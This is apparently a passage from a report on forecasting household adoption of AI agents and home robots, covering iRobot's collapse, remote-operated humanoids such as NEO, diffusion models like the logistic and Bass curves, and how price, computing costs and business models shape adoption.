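iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025, when it still had 42 percent of the US robot vacuum market. Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, describes several causes. Cheaper Chinese rivals and supply problems after the pandemic had reduced iRobot's earnings since 2021. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion, but the deal collapsed in 2024 after European regulators raised competition concerns. iRobot then laid off 31 percent of its staff and fell behind on payments to Picea, the Chinese firm that made most of its robots. In 2025 a 46 percent US tariff on goods from Vietnam, where Picea builds most Roombas, cost iRobot another $23 million. Picea took over the company and cancelled its debts.

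None of these causes is a loss of interest in robot vacuums. Worldwide shipments grew by about a tenth in 2024, to roughly 20 million, while iRobot's revenue fell by almost a quarter. Anyone who had used iRobot's accounts to track adoption would have wrongly concluded that the market was shrinking.

A forecaster who estimates total robot vacuum sales from Roomba's sales, assuming a fixed market share, will undercount by more as that share falls. In 2016 Roomba had about 70 percent of sales, and Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, called the company's lead "easily defensible". At that share, every 100 Roombas sold imply about 143 robot vacuums sold in total. At the later share of 42 percent, they imply 238. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the first seems to be worldwide and the second is for the US, but a forecaster who kept using the old ratio would have missed about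 two-fifths of sales.

Forecasts of AI agents could go wrong in the same way if they rely on Muse's user numbers. Meta might lose users to Dots or Alexa+ while the number of homes with an agent keeps rising, so a forecaster needs either surveys that cover every brand or an up-to-date figure for Meta's market share.

A company's failure can still reduce use of a product that depends on its servers. Liebergall notes that existing Roombas should keep cleaning without the app or cloud connection even if Picea broke up iRobot. But a software agent could not keep working if its maker switched off the computers it runs on, and some earlier home robots also could not work without their makers' servers.

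### Jibo and Astro

Jibo was a tabletop robot whose inventor, the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, raised over $3 million from the public in 2014. It went on general sale in 2017 for $899, when a $50 Amazon speaker could also answer questions, play music and set timers. Jibo could turn to face people, dance and take photographs, but it couldn't pick anything up. The company failed in 2018, and the next year owners learned that the servers most of the robot's abilities relied on would be shut down.

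Amazon announced Astro, a home robot, in September 2021 at an introductory price of about $1,000. It had wheels, a screen for a face and a camera on an extending pole. It could patrol the house, follow its owner during a video call and carry a drink if somebody loaded it, but it had no arms and could not climb stairs. Nearly three years later, Amazon was still selling the home version by invitation only. Amazon launched a business version in late 2023 and withdrew it within a year.

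Both robots had bodies but did almost no physical work, whereas the Roomba, though far less sociable, cleaned the floor. The two robots mostly offered conversation, reminders, music and cameras, which households could get from a phone or a speaker for much less money.

1X, which makes a humanoid home robot called NEO, recently showed one of the robot's heads, without a body, choosing a film on a television by voice command. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that 1X employees already use such heads to control devices in their homes, and suggests that the robot's "brain" may be at least as useful as its hands and feet. If so, that is a reason to expect few people to buy NEO, because a kitchen speaker can have much the same brain.

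### Humanoid robots in late 2026

1X opened orders for NEO on October 28, 2025. The robot is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and has a soft body. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for customers willing to wait longer, according to *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that renters commit to six months. They would pay $2,994 over that period.

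1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days, the company's entire planned production for the next year. But a reservation required only a refundable deposit of $200, or 1 percent of the purchase price. Among the adoption measures used for software agents, a reservation is roughly comparable to a download. If all 10,000 robots went to different American homes, about one household in 13,000 would have one.

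Even those deliveries have been slow to start. At the end of April 2026, 1X was sending the first robots from its Californian factory to its own staff to test at home. It promised to deliver to its first customers in 2026 and to others later. On October 25 the Russian magazine Компьютерра announced in a headline that humanoids had "finally" arrived in people's flats, but nine days later Koetsier was still calling NEO "upcoming" and citing a promise of deliveries that year. A forecaster should wait for a count of robots in customers' homes before plotting the first point on the adoption curve.

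NEO's closest rival, Isaac 1 from the American company Weave Robotics, is less ambitious. It has wheels instead of legs and no fingers (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). It folds laundry, makes beds and tidies rooms. Weave began taking orders in July at $7,999, or $449 a month (PYMNTS, 2026, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*), and planned to ship the first robots in the autumn.

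Other makers are further behind. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking $200 deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot that would fetch objects, water plants and remember where it last saw the keys. The company expects to charge $20,000 and deliver in 2028 or later, and the design still needs major changes (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Tesla plans to deliver its humanoid, Optimus, to outside customers around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in October that the robot's hands, AI and durability all needed more work, and one aim is a robot that doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

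Worldwide shipment totals can make home humanoids look more common than they are. Manufacturers shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from theme parks, shops and public venues. Even if all 38,000 had gone to American homes, only 0.03 percent of American households would have one.

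### The remote operator

People remotely controlled NEO for much of the housework in its early demonstrations. Around the time of the launch, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot, which loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge. A 1X employee in a virtual reality headset controlled all of these actions, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026).

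1X is open about using human operators for chores its NEO robot doesn't know. At launch it said that NEO could open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. For chores the robot doesn't know, the owner picks a task and a time in the app. An operator connects then and guides the robot through the work, and 1X uses the recording to train its AI. The operator can see inside the home through the robot's cameras. 1X's safeguards include blurring people and letting owners put rooms off limits.

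Similarly, Isaac 1 can fold shirts and shorts alone, but a remote operator takes over for trousers and other complicated tasks, according to IT之家's *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026).

Using operators at first is sensible because a home is much less predictable than a factory. Компьютерра gives the examples of a sock under the sofa and cups moved to another cupboard the night before. Simulations cover this variety poorly, so the robot has to learn in real homes, and operators can help it finish chores such as the dishes while it learns.

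However, a robot whose hands copy a remote operator's movements is not acting as an AI agent, so sales of NEO could grow quickly while the number of physical AI agents in homes stayed near zero. A better measure would be the share of chores that robots finish without an operator, but neither 1X nor Weave has published that figure.

Relying on human operators limits growth. If 100,000 robots each needed an hour of an operator's time a day, a company would need 12,500 operators working eight-hour shifts each day. It could hire that many, but it could hardly hire the 1.25 million needed for ten million robots, so widespread adoption depends on the robots learning to work alone.

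Home robots may learn quickly. 1X announced in January 2026 that a new AI model lets NEO attempt tasks with unfamiliar objects and in unfamiliar places, and the company can send such improvements to robots it has already sold. In July it presented new hands that can sense touch and control their grip. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, was impressed by the hardware but judged that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, is more pessimistic about humanoids in general. Liebergall quotes his prediction that "a lot of money will have disappeared" over the next 15 years trying to make them work.

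### How far apart to forecast robots and software

Physical agents need their own adoption curve, with a later start and a wider margin of error than the curve for software agents. It should exclude robot vacuums, which clean floors but can't do other chores such as loading a dishwasher. Including them would start a forecast for "home robots" at 13 percent of adults or more.

Production limits alone put home robots years behind Muse. Golder and Tellis found that products take off, on average, when they reach 1.7 percent of homes, which would take about 2.2 million robots in the US today. 1X hopes to be making 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that rate, it would need 22 years to make 2.2 million, while Muse probably reached at least that many homes in its first six weeks.

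Production will grow if people want the robots. If 1X made 100,000 in 2028 and doubled its output every year, its total output would pass 2.2 million in 2032. Golder and Tellis's six-year average, counted from 2026, gives the same year. But this calculation assumes that 1X meets its target, every robot goes to an American home and none breaks down, so 2032 is closer to an early estimate than a central one. Tesla could speed up adoption, since it is installing a production line designed for a million robots a year. However, it expects to need at least a year to reach that rate and plans to supply industry first.

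Widespread adoption also takes time after sales take off. Microwave ovens needed more than a decade to reach a tenth of homes, and early sales figures suggest that robot vacuums did too. A reasonable starting assumption is that general-purpose robots will reach a tenth of US homes at least ten years after software agents do, with a substantial chance that they never will. If companies deliver large numbers of robots to paying customers, and human operators do little of the work, that would be a good reason to shorten the estimated gap.

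## Fitting a curve and estimating its error

General-purpose home robots have no adoption figures yet, but smartphones, chatbots and smart speakers have years of them. A forecaster can use a spreadsheet to fit a curve to these figures in minutes and extend it into the future. Estimating how wrong the forecast could be takes longer, and it matters most for products as new as household AI agents.

### The logistic curve

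The simplest S-shaped formula is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

F(t) is the share of people or households that have the product at time t, in years. K is the ceiling. The midpoint, t₀, is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The steepness of the curve depends on r. The notation exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(F / (K − F)) = r(t − t₀). The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of adopters divided by people who will adopt eventually but haven't yet. The log-odds rise by r, the log-odds growth rate, every year. Plotted against time, they form a straight line, so a forecaster who has chosen a ceiling K can calculate r from two surveys.

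At 10 percent of the ceiling, one person has adopted for every nine who will adopt later, so the log-odds are ln(1/9), or −2.197. At 90 percent they are ln(9), or +2.197. The difference is 4.39, so at a growth rate of r, going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.39/r years. Van den Bulte's figures for electrical products, 13.8 years in 1946 and 6.9 years in 1980, correspond to growth rates of 0.32 and 0.64 a year.

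In Pew's surveys, chatbot use rose from 33 to 49 percent of adults in about 18 months. Assuming everyone will eventually use a chatbot, the log-odds of use rose by 0.668, from ln(33/67), or −0.708, to ln(49/51), or −0.040. This is about 0.45 a year. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent would take just under ten years.

With a lower ceiling, the same two surveys give a different growth rate and a different forecast.

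| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds growth rate | Forecast for February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.45 a year | 79% |
| 80% | 0.54 a year | 71% |
| 60% | 0.86 a year | 59% |

All three curves pass exactly through both of Pew's figures. The curve with the lowest ceiling has almost twice the growth rate of the one with the highest, yet it gives the lowest forecast because it is already close to levelling off. A growth rate therefore can't be interpreted without the ceiling.

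Small survey errors can also change the estimated growth rate considerably. With a ceiling of 100 percent, if the true figures were 35 and 47 percent, the rate would be 0.33 a year, and adoption would take 13 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. If they were 31 and 51 percent, the rate would be 0.56 a year, and it would take 8 years. Pew also changed its question between the two surveys, so this range may be too narrow.

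### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass published a model with two separate reasons for adopting a product. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give its equation as:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, so it runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying it by the ceiling gives the share of all homes that have the product. The left side, dF/dt, is the speed at which F grows. The term (1 − F) is the share of eventual adopters who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which they adopt regardless of how many others have. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much their adoption rate rises as others adopt. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q.

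Starting from no adopters, the solution is:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, which forecasters often use. With these values, p + q is 0.41 and q/p is 12.67. After five years, exp(−0.41 × 5) is 0.129. The numerator is then 0.871 and the denominator is 1 + 12.67 × 0.129, or 2.63, so F is 0.33.

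Other averages give much slower adoption. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, fitted the model to 32 successful American household products and found averages of p = 0.0076 and q = 0.2759.

| Years | Share of the ceiling, Sultan and colleagues' averages | Share of the ceiling, Kohli and colleagues' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
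| 3 | 15% | 3% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 81% | 30% |

Yearly sales to new adopters peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. This is 2.54/0.41, or 6.2 years, for Sultan and colleagues' averages and 12.7 years for the household products. The time to the peak about doubles even though the coefficients look alike and Kohli and colleagues call the two sets of averages similar.

Individual products also differ widely from the average. In the same 32 products, p ranges from 0.00002 for the dishwasher to 0.097 for the electric knife, and q from 0.05 for the fluorescent lamp to 0.67 for the food processor. The choice of year zero adds uncertainty. Following Bass, researchers usually set it when sales become noticeable, at 1 to 3 percent of their eventual peak or total, rather than at the first sale.

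A high q does not prove that people copied their neighbours. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, describe a rival explanation in which people differ in income, patience or need. As the price falls, more of them can afford the product, and because middling incomes are the most common, sales are slow, then fast, then slow again. Both explanations produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit is not evidence for one over the other. If imitation drives the adoption of agents, a burst of advertising can start a lasting rise, but if people are waiting for a lower price or fewer mistakes, the advertising mostly attracts people who would have adopted them anyway.

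### Why early figures cannot fix the ceiling

Suppose a forecaster in 2019 had Edison Research's first three figures for smart speaker ownership, 7, 18 and 23 percent, and could not decide between a ceiling of 40 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, close to the smartphone's. For each ceiling, the forecaster could convert the figures to log-odds, fit a straight line to the three points, and convert the line back into percentages.

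| Year | Actual ownership | Curve with a 40% ceiling | Curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| 2018 | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| 2019 | 23% | 24% | 25% |
| 2020 | 27% | 32% | 40% |
| 2021 | 33% | 36% | 55% |
| 2022 | 35% | 38% | 69% |
| 2026 | 39% | 40% | 88% |

The curves stay within one percentage point of each other over the three years used for the fit, but differ by 30 points three years later. The lower curve turned out to be nearly right, but we know only in hindsight that 40 percent was the better ceiling. A forecaster who expected speakers to become as common as smartphones would have chosen 90 percent.

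Using software to estimate the ceiling would not have helped. The logistic curve that passes exactly through all three points levels off at 24 percent, one point above the latest survey, and ownership passed that level within a year. The estimated ceiling would have been 32 percent if the surveys had found 16 and 25 percent instead of 18 and 23, and each of those two-point differences is about the margin of error for a survey of Edison's size.

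*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. On a logistic curve, adoption F grows at a rate of r(1 − F/K) a year, so the ceiling K affects growth only through the bracket. When 5 percent of homes have a product, the bracket is 0.875 for a ceiling of 40 percent and 0.944 for a ceiling of 90 percent. If ownership rises to 7.5 percent in a year with the lower ceiling, it rises to about 7.7 percent with the higher one, a difference too small for any ordinary survey to detect.

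Better data would not always solve the problem, because real adoption need not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which growth starts to slow only at half the ceiling. Before that point, curves with quite different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, error-free data could not distinguish them. The researchers also simulated an infection in a population split into groups of 10 and 90 percent. Two versions with different immunity and incubation periods gave the same case numbers for 18 days, then diverged sharply.

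Early users of a new product are a similar minority. If the people who first took up Comet and Muse differ from everyone else, their behaviour may be a poor guide to when the majority will follow. Blank and colleagues found such a difference in ChatGPT use, where the gap between younger and older households widened over time.

According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits also tend to err by putting the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They advise treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. For Muse, which had probably reached 2 to 6 percent of US households in October, a fitted ceiling would tend to fall between 4 and 12 percent whatever the true ceiling was.

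### How large the errors are

In the 1990s Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the errors by simulation. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* reports some 35,000 fits to artificial data with random errors added. For example, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) reports that if the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each figure is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. For an estimated ceiling of 50 percent of homes, the range would be 40 to 60 percent.

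A forecaster can't tell whether the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. The three speaker surveys covered nearly all of the fitted curve because the fitted ceiling was 24 percent. Modis warns that fitting programs generally make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he fits the curve several times, giving different weights to different years, and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

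Estimates from the Bass model also shift as more data arrive. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding years of data. Each time observed adoption grew by 10 percent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and the imitation coefficient q fell by about 10 percent. Even in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic generally made the estimates shift more, because the same few data points had to determine more unknowns.

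*The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later paper, disputes how general this pattern is. It found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions, depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed towards early or late buyers. A forecaster therefore can't correct the bias by adding a standard 20 percent to the ceiling.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026), a Bass curve fitted to early sales of home solar panels missed the number of adopters in later quarters by 47 percent on average. The researchers attribute the error to fitting the curve early, before adoption had taken its S-shape. Their own model, which represents each household's decision and allows for people who wait for better terms, missed by 16 percent. But it needed much more data than a series of totals, and nobody outside the AI companies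 has such data for agents.

*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to about 112,000 installations and estimated a ceiling of 118,600, only 6 percent higher. It concludes that the market is quickly approaching saturation. That may be correct, since the fitted midpoint had passed more than a year earlier. But Van den Bulte and Lilien found estimated ceilings just above the last observation in study after study, so a temporary slowdown could have produced the same result.

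Outside information can narrow the range of ceiling estimates. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the midpoint and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though single estimates were much less reliable. This supports taking the growth rate of agents from comparable products, even though forecasts by analogy also have large errors.

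Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, recommend instead setting the ceiling using evidence other than sales, such as a survey of what people intend to buy in the long run, and estimating only p and q from sales. Adobe's failed forecast for smart speakers suggests that buying intentions are a poor basis for the ceiling. With so little data on agents, it seems safer to fit the curve under several ceilings, keep all the results, and include their spread in the forecast.

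### The dip after early growth

Logistic and Bass curves are smooth, but sales of many products fall after their first years of growth and recover later. Marketing researchers call this dip a saddle. In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) explain it by dividing buyers into an early market of enthusiasts and a main market of everyone else. If the two groups rarely talk to each other, sales to enthusiasts can decline before the main market starts buying.

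They tested the idea in a simulation of individual consumers. Sales dipped in more than half of the simulated cases when the groups communicated little with each other, but in fewer than 5 percent when people communicated almost as much across groups as within them. *Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006) later examined seven real products and found a clear dip for every one except mobile phones. Its model of weak communication between groups explained four of the six dips well.

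The dip is common outside the United States too. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, studied 10 products in 19 countries and found 148 dips. On average, the dip began nine years after takeoff, when 30 percent of households had the product. Sales fell 29 percent at the lowest point and took eight years to recover. For entertainment and information products, the evidence supported two explanations, the gap between groups of adopters and new technology, which can lead people to wait for the next version. For kitchen and laundry appliances, recessions mattered instead of the gap. German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and fell in the next year's recession.

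Ownership can keep rising when sales fall. If ownership was rising by 10 percentage points a year and every buyer was a new owner, a 29 percent drop in sales would still leave it rising by about 7 points a year. The adoption curve would become less steep, just as it does near a ceiling, so a forecaster who fits a logistic curve then will estimate too low a ceiling.

The plateau in smart speaker ownership may reflect a temporary dip in new owners, because it is close to the average ownership level at which such dips begin. But ownership barely changed for four years, so the number of new owners must have fallen much further than in a typical dip. A true ceiling seems more likely, unless the rise in 2026 continues.

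Agents could face a similar division between groups. A software engineer's praise for an agent that sorts work email may not persuade a retired couple to let it order their groceries. But Meta can advertise Muse to both groups at once, and families tend to include people from each. If new sign-ups fall, surveys by age and occupation would show whether most likely early adopters have already signed up or interest is falling in every group.

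### People who try a product and drop it

The Bass model counts people who adopt and assumes that they never stop. This works for the first purchase of a refrigerator, but an agent's user can leave at any time. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model that subtracts people who leave. Without its random fluctuations, it is:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) − μF

F is the share of potential users who currently use the product, and μ is the rate at which users leave. F stops growing when as many people leave as join. Setting dF/dt to zero and solving for F gives the new ceiling, calculated here for p = 0.03 and q = 0.38.

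| Users who leave each year (μ) | Level at which use settles, as a share of potential users |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 30% | 35% |

An ordinary Bass curve fitted to the user numbers in the third row would suggest that about half of the potential users had no interest in the product, when many of them would have tried it and left. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that former users are as easy to win over as people who have never tried the product, which is probably false for someone whose agent sent a private message to the wrong person.

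Some users leave at a steady yearly rate, but many others give up an app within days. Suppose one million new people try an agent every month for six months, after which the advertising ends and only 200,000 try it each month. A quarter of those who try it stay for good, and the rest leave after their first month. In the sixth month the agent has 2.25 million users, made up of the million newcomers and a quarter of the five million who came before. That number falls to 1.7 million in the seventh month and recovers to only 1.95 million by the twelfth. Between the sixth and twelfth months, the total who have ever tried it rises from 6 million to 7.2 million.

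These user numbers look like a saddle but have a different cause, since nobody stopped recommending the agent and the same share of newcomers stayed every month. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first six months would have predicted continued growth, and one who fitted it to months five to seven might have concluded that the product had failed. A forecaster can avoid both errors by fitting the curve to the number of people who have tried the product and separately estimating the share who stay, though for Muse that share is still mostly guesswork.

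### Curves fitted to generative AI

Few researchers have fitted such curves to AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), which models boom-and-bust cycles in adoption, notes that few quantitative models of AI's diffusion exist. Most of those it lists concern patents, firms or a single institution, not homes.

*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then approaches its ceiling slowly. It found very rapid growth from the start, without the usual slow early years. But the data count people worldwide who speak a language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. When a company releases a model in many languages, millions of people join the count at once, whether or not they ever use it. The curve therefore measures availability, as a count of Prime members offered Alexa+ would,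 and is no reason to leave out the slow start when forecasting use.

Early plateaus can mislead in the other direction, because one use of a product can level off while the product itself keeps spreading. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated how much text people wrote with AI help. In consumer complaints, the share surged a few months after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off, standing at 17.7 percent in August 2024. In press releases on PRNewswire, it reached 16.4 percent in December 2023 and stayed there until September 2024. A logistic curve would have fitted both series well, with a ceiling below 20 percent. Yet the share of American adults using chatbots rose by 16 percentage points over the next year and a half.

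Use of an individual AI model can decline while overall AI use grows. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) counted the scientific papers that cite each language model and found that citations rise, peak and fall, and that this happens faster for newer models. The paper suggests that better models displace older ones, although its data can't prove this. An S-shaped curve never falls, so it suits the whole category of household agents better than it suits Muse or any other single product.

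*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) models the adoption of AI agents in three stages. A person first tries a chatbot as a novelty, then uses AI inside familiar software, and finally delegates whole tasks to an agent. Each stage could have its own growth rate and ceiling. Survey data are good enough to fit a rough curve to chatbot use, but no company has published even two comparable counts of households that let an agent act unattended. The growth rate and ceiling for that stage have to come from other products or from judgement.

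## Adjusting for price and computing cost

A free agent ought to spread further than one that costs $100 a month, but neither the logistic curve nor the Bass model includes price. A forecaster can add it with a small change to the Bass model. The provider also pays for computing every time an agent does something, a running cost that earlier household products mostly lacked.

### Price in the Bass model

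*Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994) generalizes the model by multiplying the speed of adoption by a factor x(t):

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F) x(t)

Lilien and colleagues define this factor as:

x(t) = 1 + α × (proportional change in price) + β × (proportional increase in advertising)

The coefficient α measures how strongly adoption responds to price. It is negative, so a price cut raises x above 1 and speeds up adoption. If α is −1.5, a 10 percent price cut raises x to 1.15, which makes adoption 15 percent faster than it would otherwise be at that point on the curve. The coefficient β measures how strongly adoption responds to increases in advertising. In this model, Meta's advertising for Muse speeds up adoption only while spending keeps growing. If spending levels off, x returns to 1.

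Amana's countertop microwave oven cost $495 in 1967, or about $1,900 in 1990 dollars. By 1990 a basic microwave cost less than $200. The price after inflation fell by about 90 percent in 23 years, or roughly 10 percent a year. If it fell steadily and α was −1.5, x was about 1.15 throughout.

A constant x multiplies p and q by the same number, which gives another ordinary Bass curve. A model without price can therefore fit the sales of a product whose price mattered a great deal, because its estimates of p and q include the effect of the falling price.

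That is a problem for anyone who borrows p and q from older products. With the averages from Sultan and colleagues, 0.03 and 0.38, adoption reaches 33 percent of its ceiling after five years. Suppose those products became 10 percent cheaper every year and α was −1.5. Dividing both coefficients by 1.15 removes the effect of price and leaves about 0.026 and 0.33, which lowers five-year adoption to 27 percent. A free agent such as Muse can't get any cheaper, so the lower figure is the fairer starting point, and it would be a mistake to speed up the borrowed curve because the agent is free.

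A product being free should instead raise the ceiling, which is the number of eventual adopters. The factor x depends only on changes in price, so it would be 1 for a robot that always cost $20,000 or one that always cost $200. Nor does x change the ceiling, though Lilien and colleagues mention other models in which the ceiling rises as the price falls. For agents, a forecaster can estimate one ceiling for a free product and another for a product that costs $20 a month. The value of α is mostly guesswork, since Lilien and colleagues recommend using managerial judgement to set the effect of price.

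### What it costs to run an agent

An agent costs its provider a little for every errand, and sometimes for waiting between errands, whereas a microwave costs its maker nothing when someone uses it. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer, and OpenAI's Adam Fry described Dots as "on the compute heavy side".

Running costs partly explain why Dots started out expensive. By extending Dots from its Pro plan to its Plus plan, OpenAI cut the price of access from $100 a month to $20 in nine weeks. For people who already paid for Plus, the extra cost of a Dot fell from $80 a month to nothing. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient models. According to Forlini, the company said GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

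The comparison comes from OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 80.6 percent on the 169 tasks, up from 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2. But the older GPT-5.6 scores 80.0 percent at about half of Astra's estimated cost. If the two cost comparisons cover similar tasks, Sol costs about two-sevenths as much as GPT-5.6. That saving is still large, but it is smaller than the one OpenAI advertised, which was measured against the more expensive Astra. OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks or the scoring method, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

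The average cost of running Dots probably also fell by less than six-sevenths, because OpenAI had already begun sending some tasks to a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in early November.

SpaceX tightened usage limits on Grok Bot because of high running costs. On November 1 Elon Musk wrote that the cost of serving it "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). Subscribers were running out of their allowance days early. One said the cap had halved, and another estimated that Grok Bot had in effect become three times as expensive. These are individual complaints, and Musk gave no figures for costs or revenue.

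The cheapest Grok Bot plan costs $30 a month. If its usage allowance were halved, the price per task would double for anyone who uses all of it, but a forecaster who tracks only the monthly price would miss the change. The better measure is the price of a month's typical errands, including any upgrade a household needs to finish them.

Meta covers most of the cost of Muse. Users pay only if they want more computing or better models, and the agent does not yet make a profit. Meta expects to use computing at least ten times as efficiently within a year, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). Companies have reason to give investors optimistic targets, but the recent fall in OpenAI's costs makes this one plausible.

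### Who pays

Agents can earn money from subscribers, sellers or advertisers. The choice affects how many homes can have an agent and whose interests it serves.

If only subscribers could have agents, the upper limit on adoption would be low. Parks Associates found in late 2025 that 16 percent of US internet households, about 20 million, used a paid AI application. That is about 15 percent of all US households, and some of them may be paying for something quite different from an agent. Parks Associates also reports that 15 percent of the roughly 41 million households with a security system, or about 6 million, pay for AI features in it. If those 6 million are all among the 20 million and pay for no other AI, about 11 percent of households pay for a chatbot or similar product.

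More people might pay for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that does the weekly shop saves more work than a chatbot that suggests recipes. Still, 58 percent of internet households in that survey used generative AI, so nearly three-quarters of those households paid nothing for it. A forecast that half of all homes will subscribe to an agent needs a reason why people would become so much more willing to pay.

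Subscriptions align the provider's interests with the user's fairly well, since the provider loses the fee if the user leaves. But with a flat fee, the provider earns most from subscribers who rarely use the agent. TechSpot cites an estimate from June that using a $200 ChatGPT plan to its limit would cost $14,000 at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Those prices may be well above OpenAI's own costs, and few subscribers use their whole allowance. Even so, the provider has a reason to tighten limits or send tasks to a cheaper model, which might make more mistakes, such as choosing the wrong swimming class.

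An agent can be free to every household if sellers pay for it. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts Meta would work on earning money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it normally does with new products. He linked the earlier timing to computing costs and to the amount of shopping people already do through Muse.

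Sellers could limit this model by refusing to take part. They have good reason to pay for customers they wouldn't otherwise get, but much less reason to pay a fee on orders from their regulars. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption among businesses to be uneven. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a shared standard that would let a shopper's agent deal directly with a business's agent. If large retailers accept it, many errands could become cheaper and more reliable, because the agent wouldn't have to click through a website made for people.

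Many chores also generate no commission. Meta earns nothing when an agent fills in a school form or messages a grandparent. If commissions were the only income, a provider would have a reason to ration the chores that busy parents most want to hand over.

The conflict of interest is greater here than with subscriptions. A parent who asks an agent for a child's car seat wants a safe one at a good price, but the provider earns more if the agent picks a seller that pays a fee, or a more expensive seat if the fee is a percentage of the price. Osmonbekov points out that Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Shoppers on a website can scroll past sponsored results, but someone who delegates the purchase may never see the options the agent left out.

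Advertising would also make it possible to offer the agent free, and could pay for chores that involve no purchase. Zuckerberg said Meta's apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, almost all of it from advertising. He also said people will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps to personalise the content and advertisements they see there. Muse could therefore help pay for itself without showing any advertisements, if what it learns from running a family's errands makes advertisements on Instagram more valuable. The ceiling on adoption would then depend less on price than on how many families accept this use of their data in exchange for the agent.

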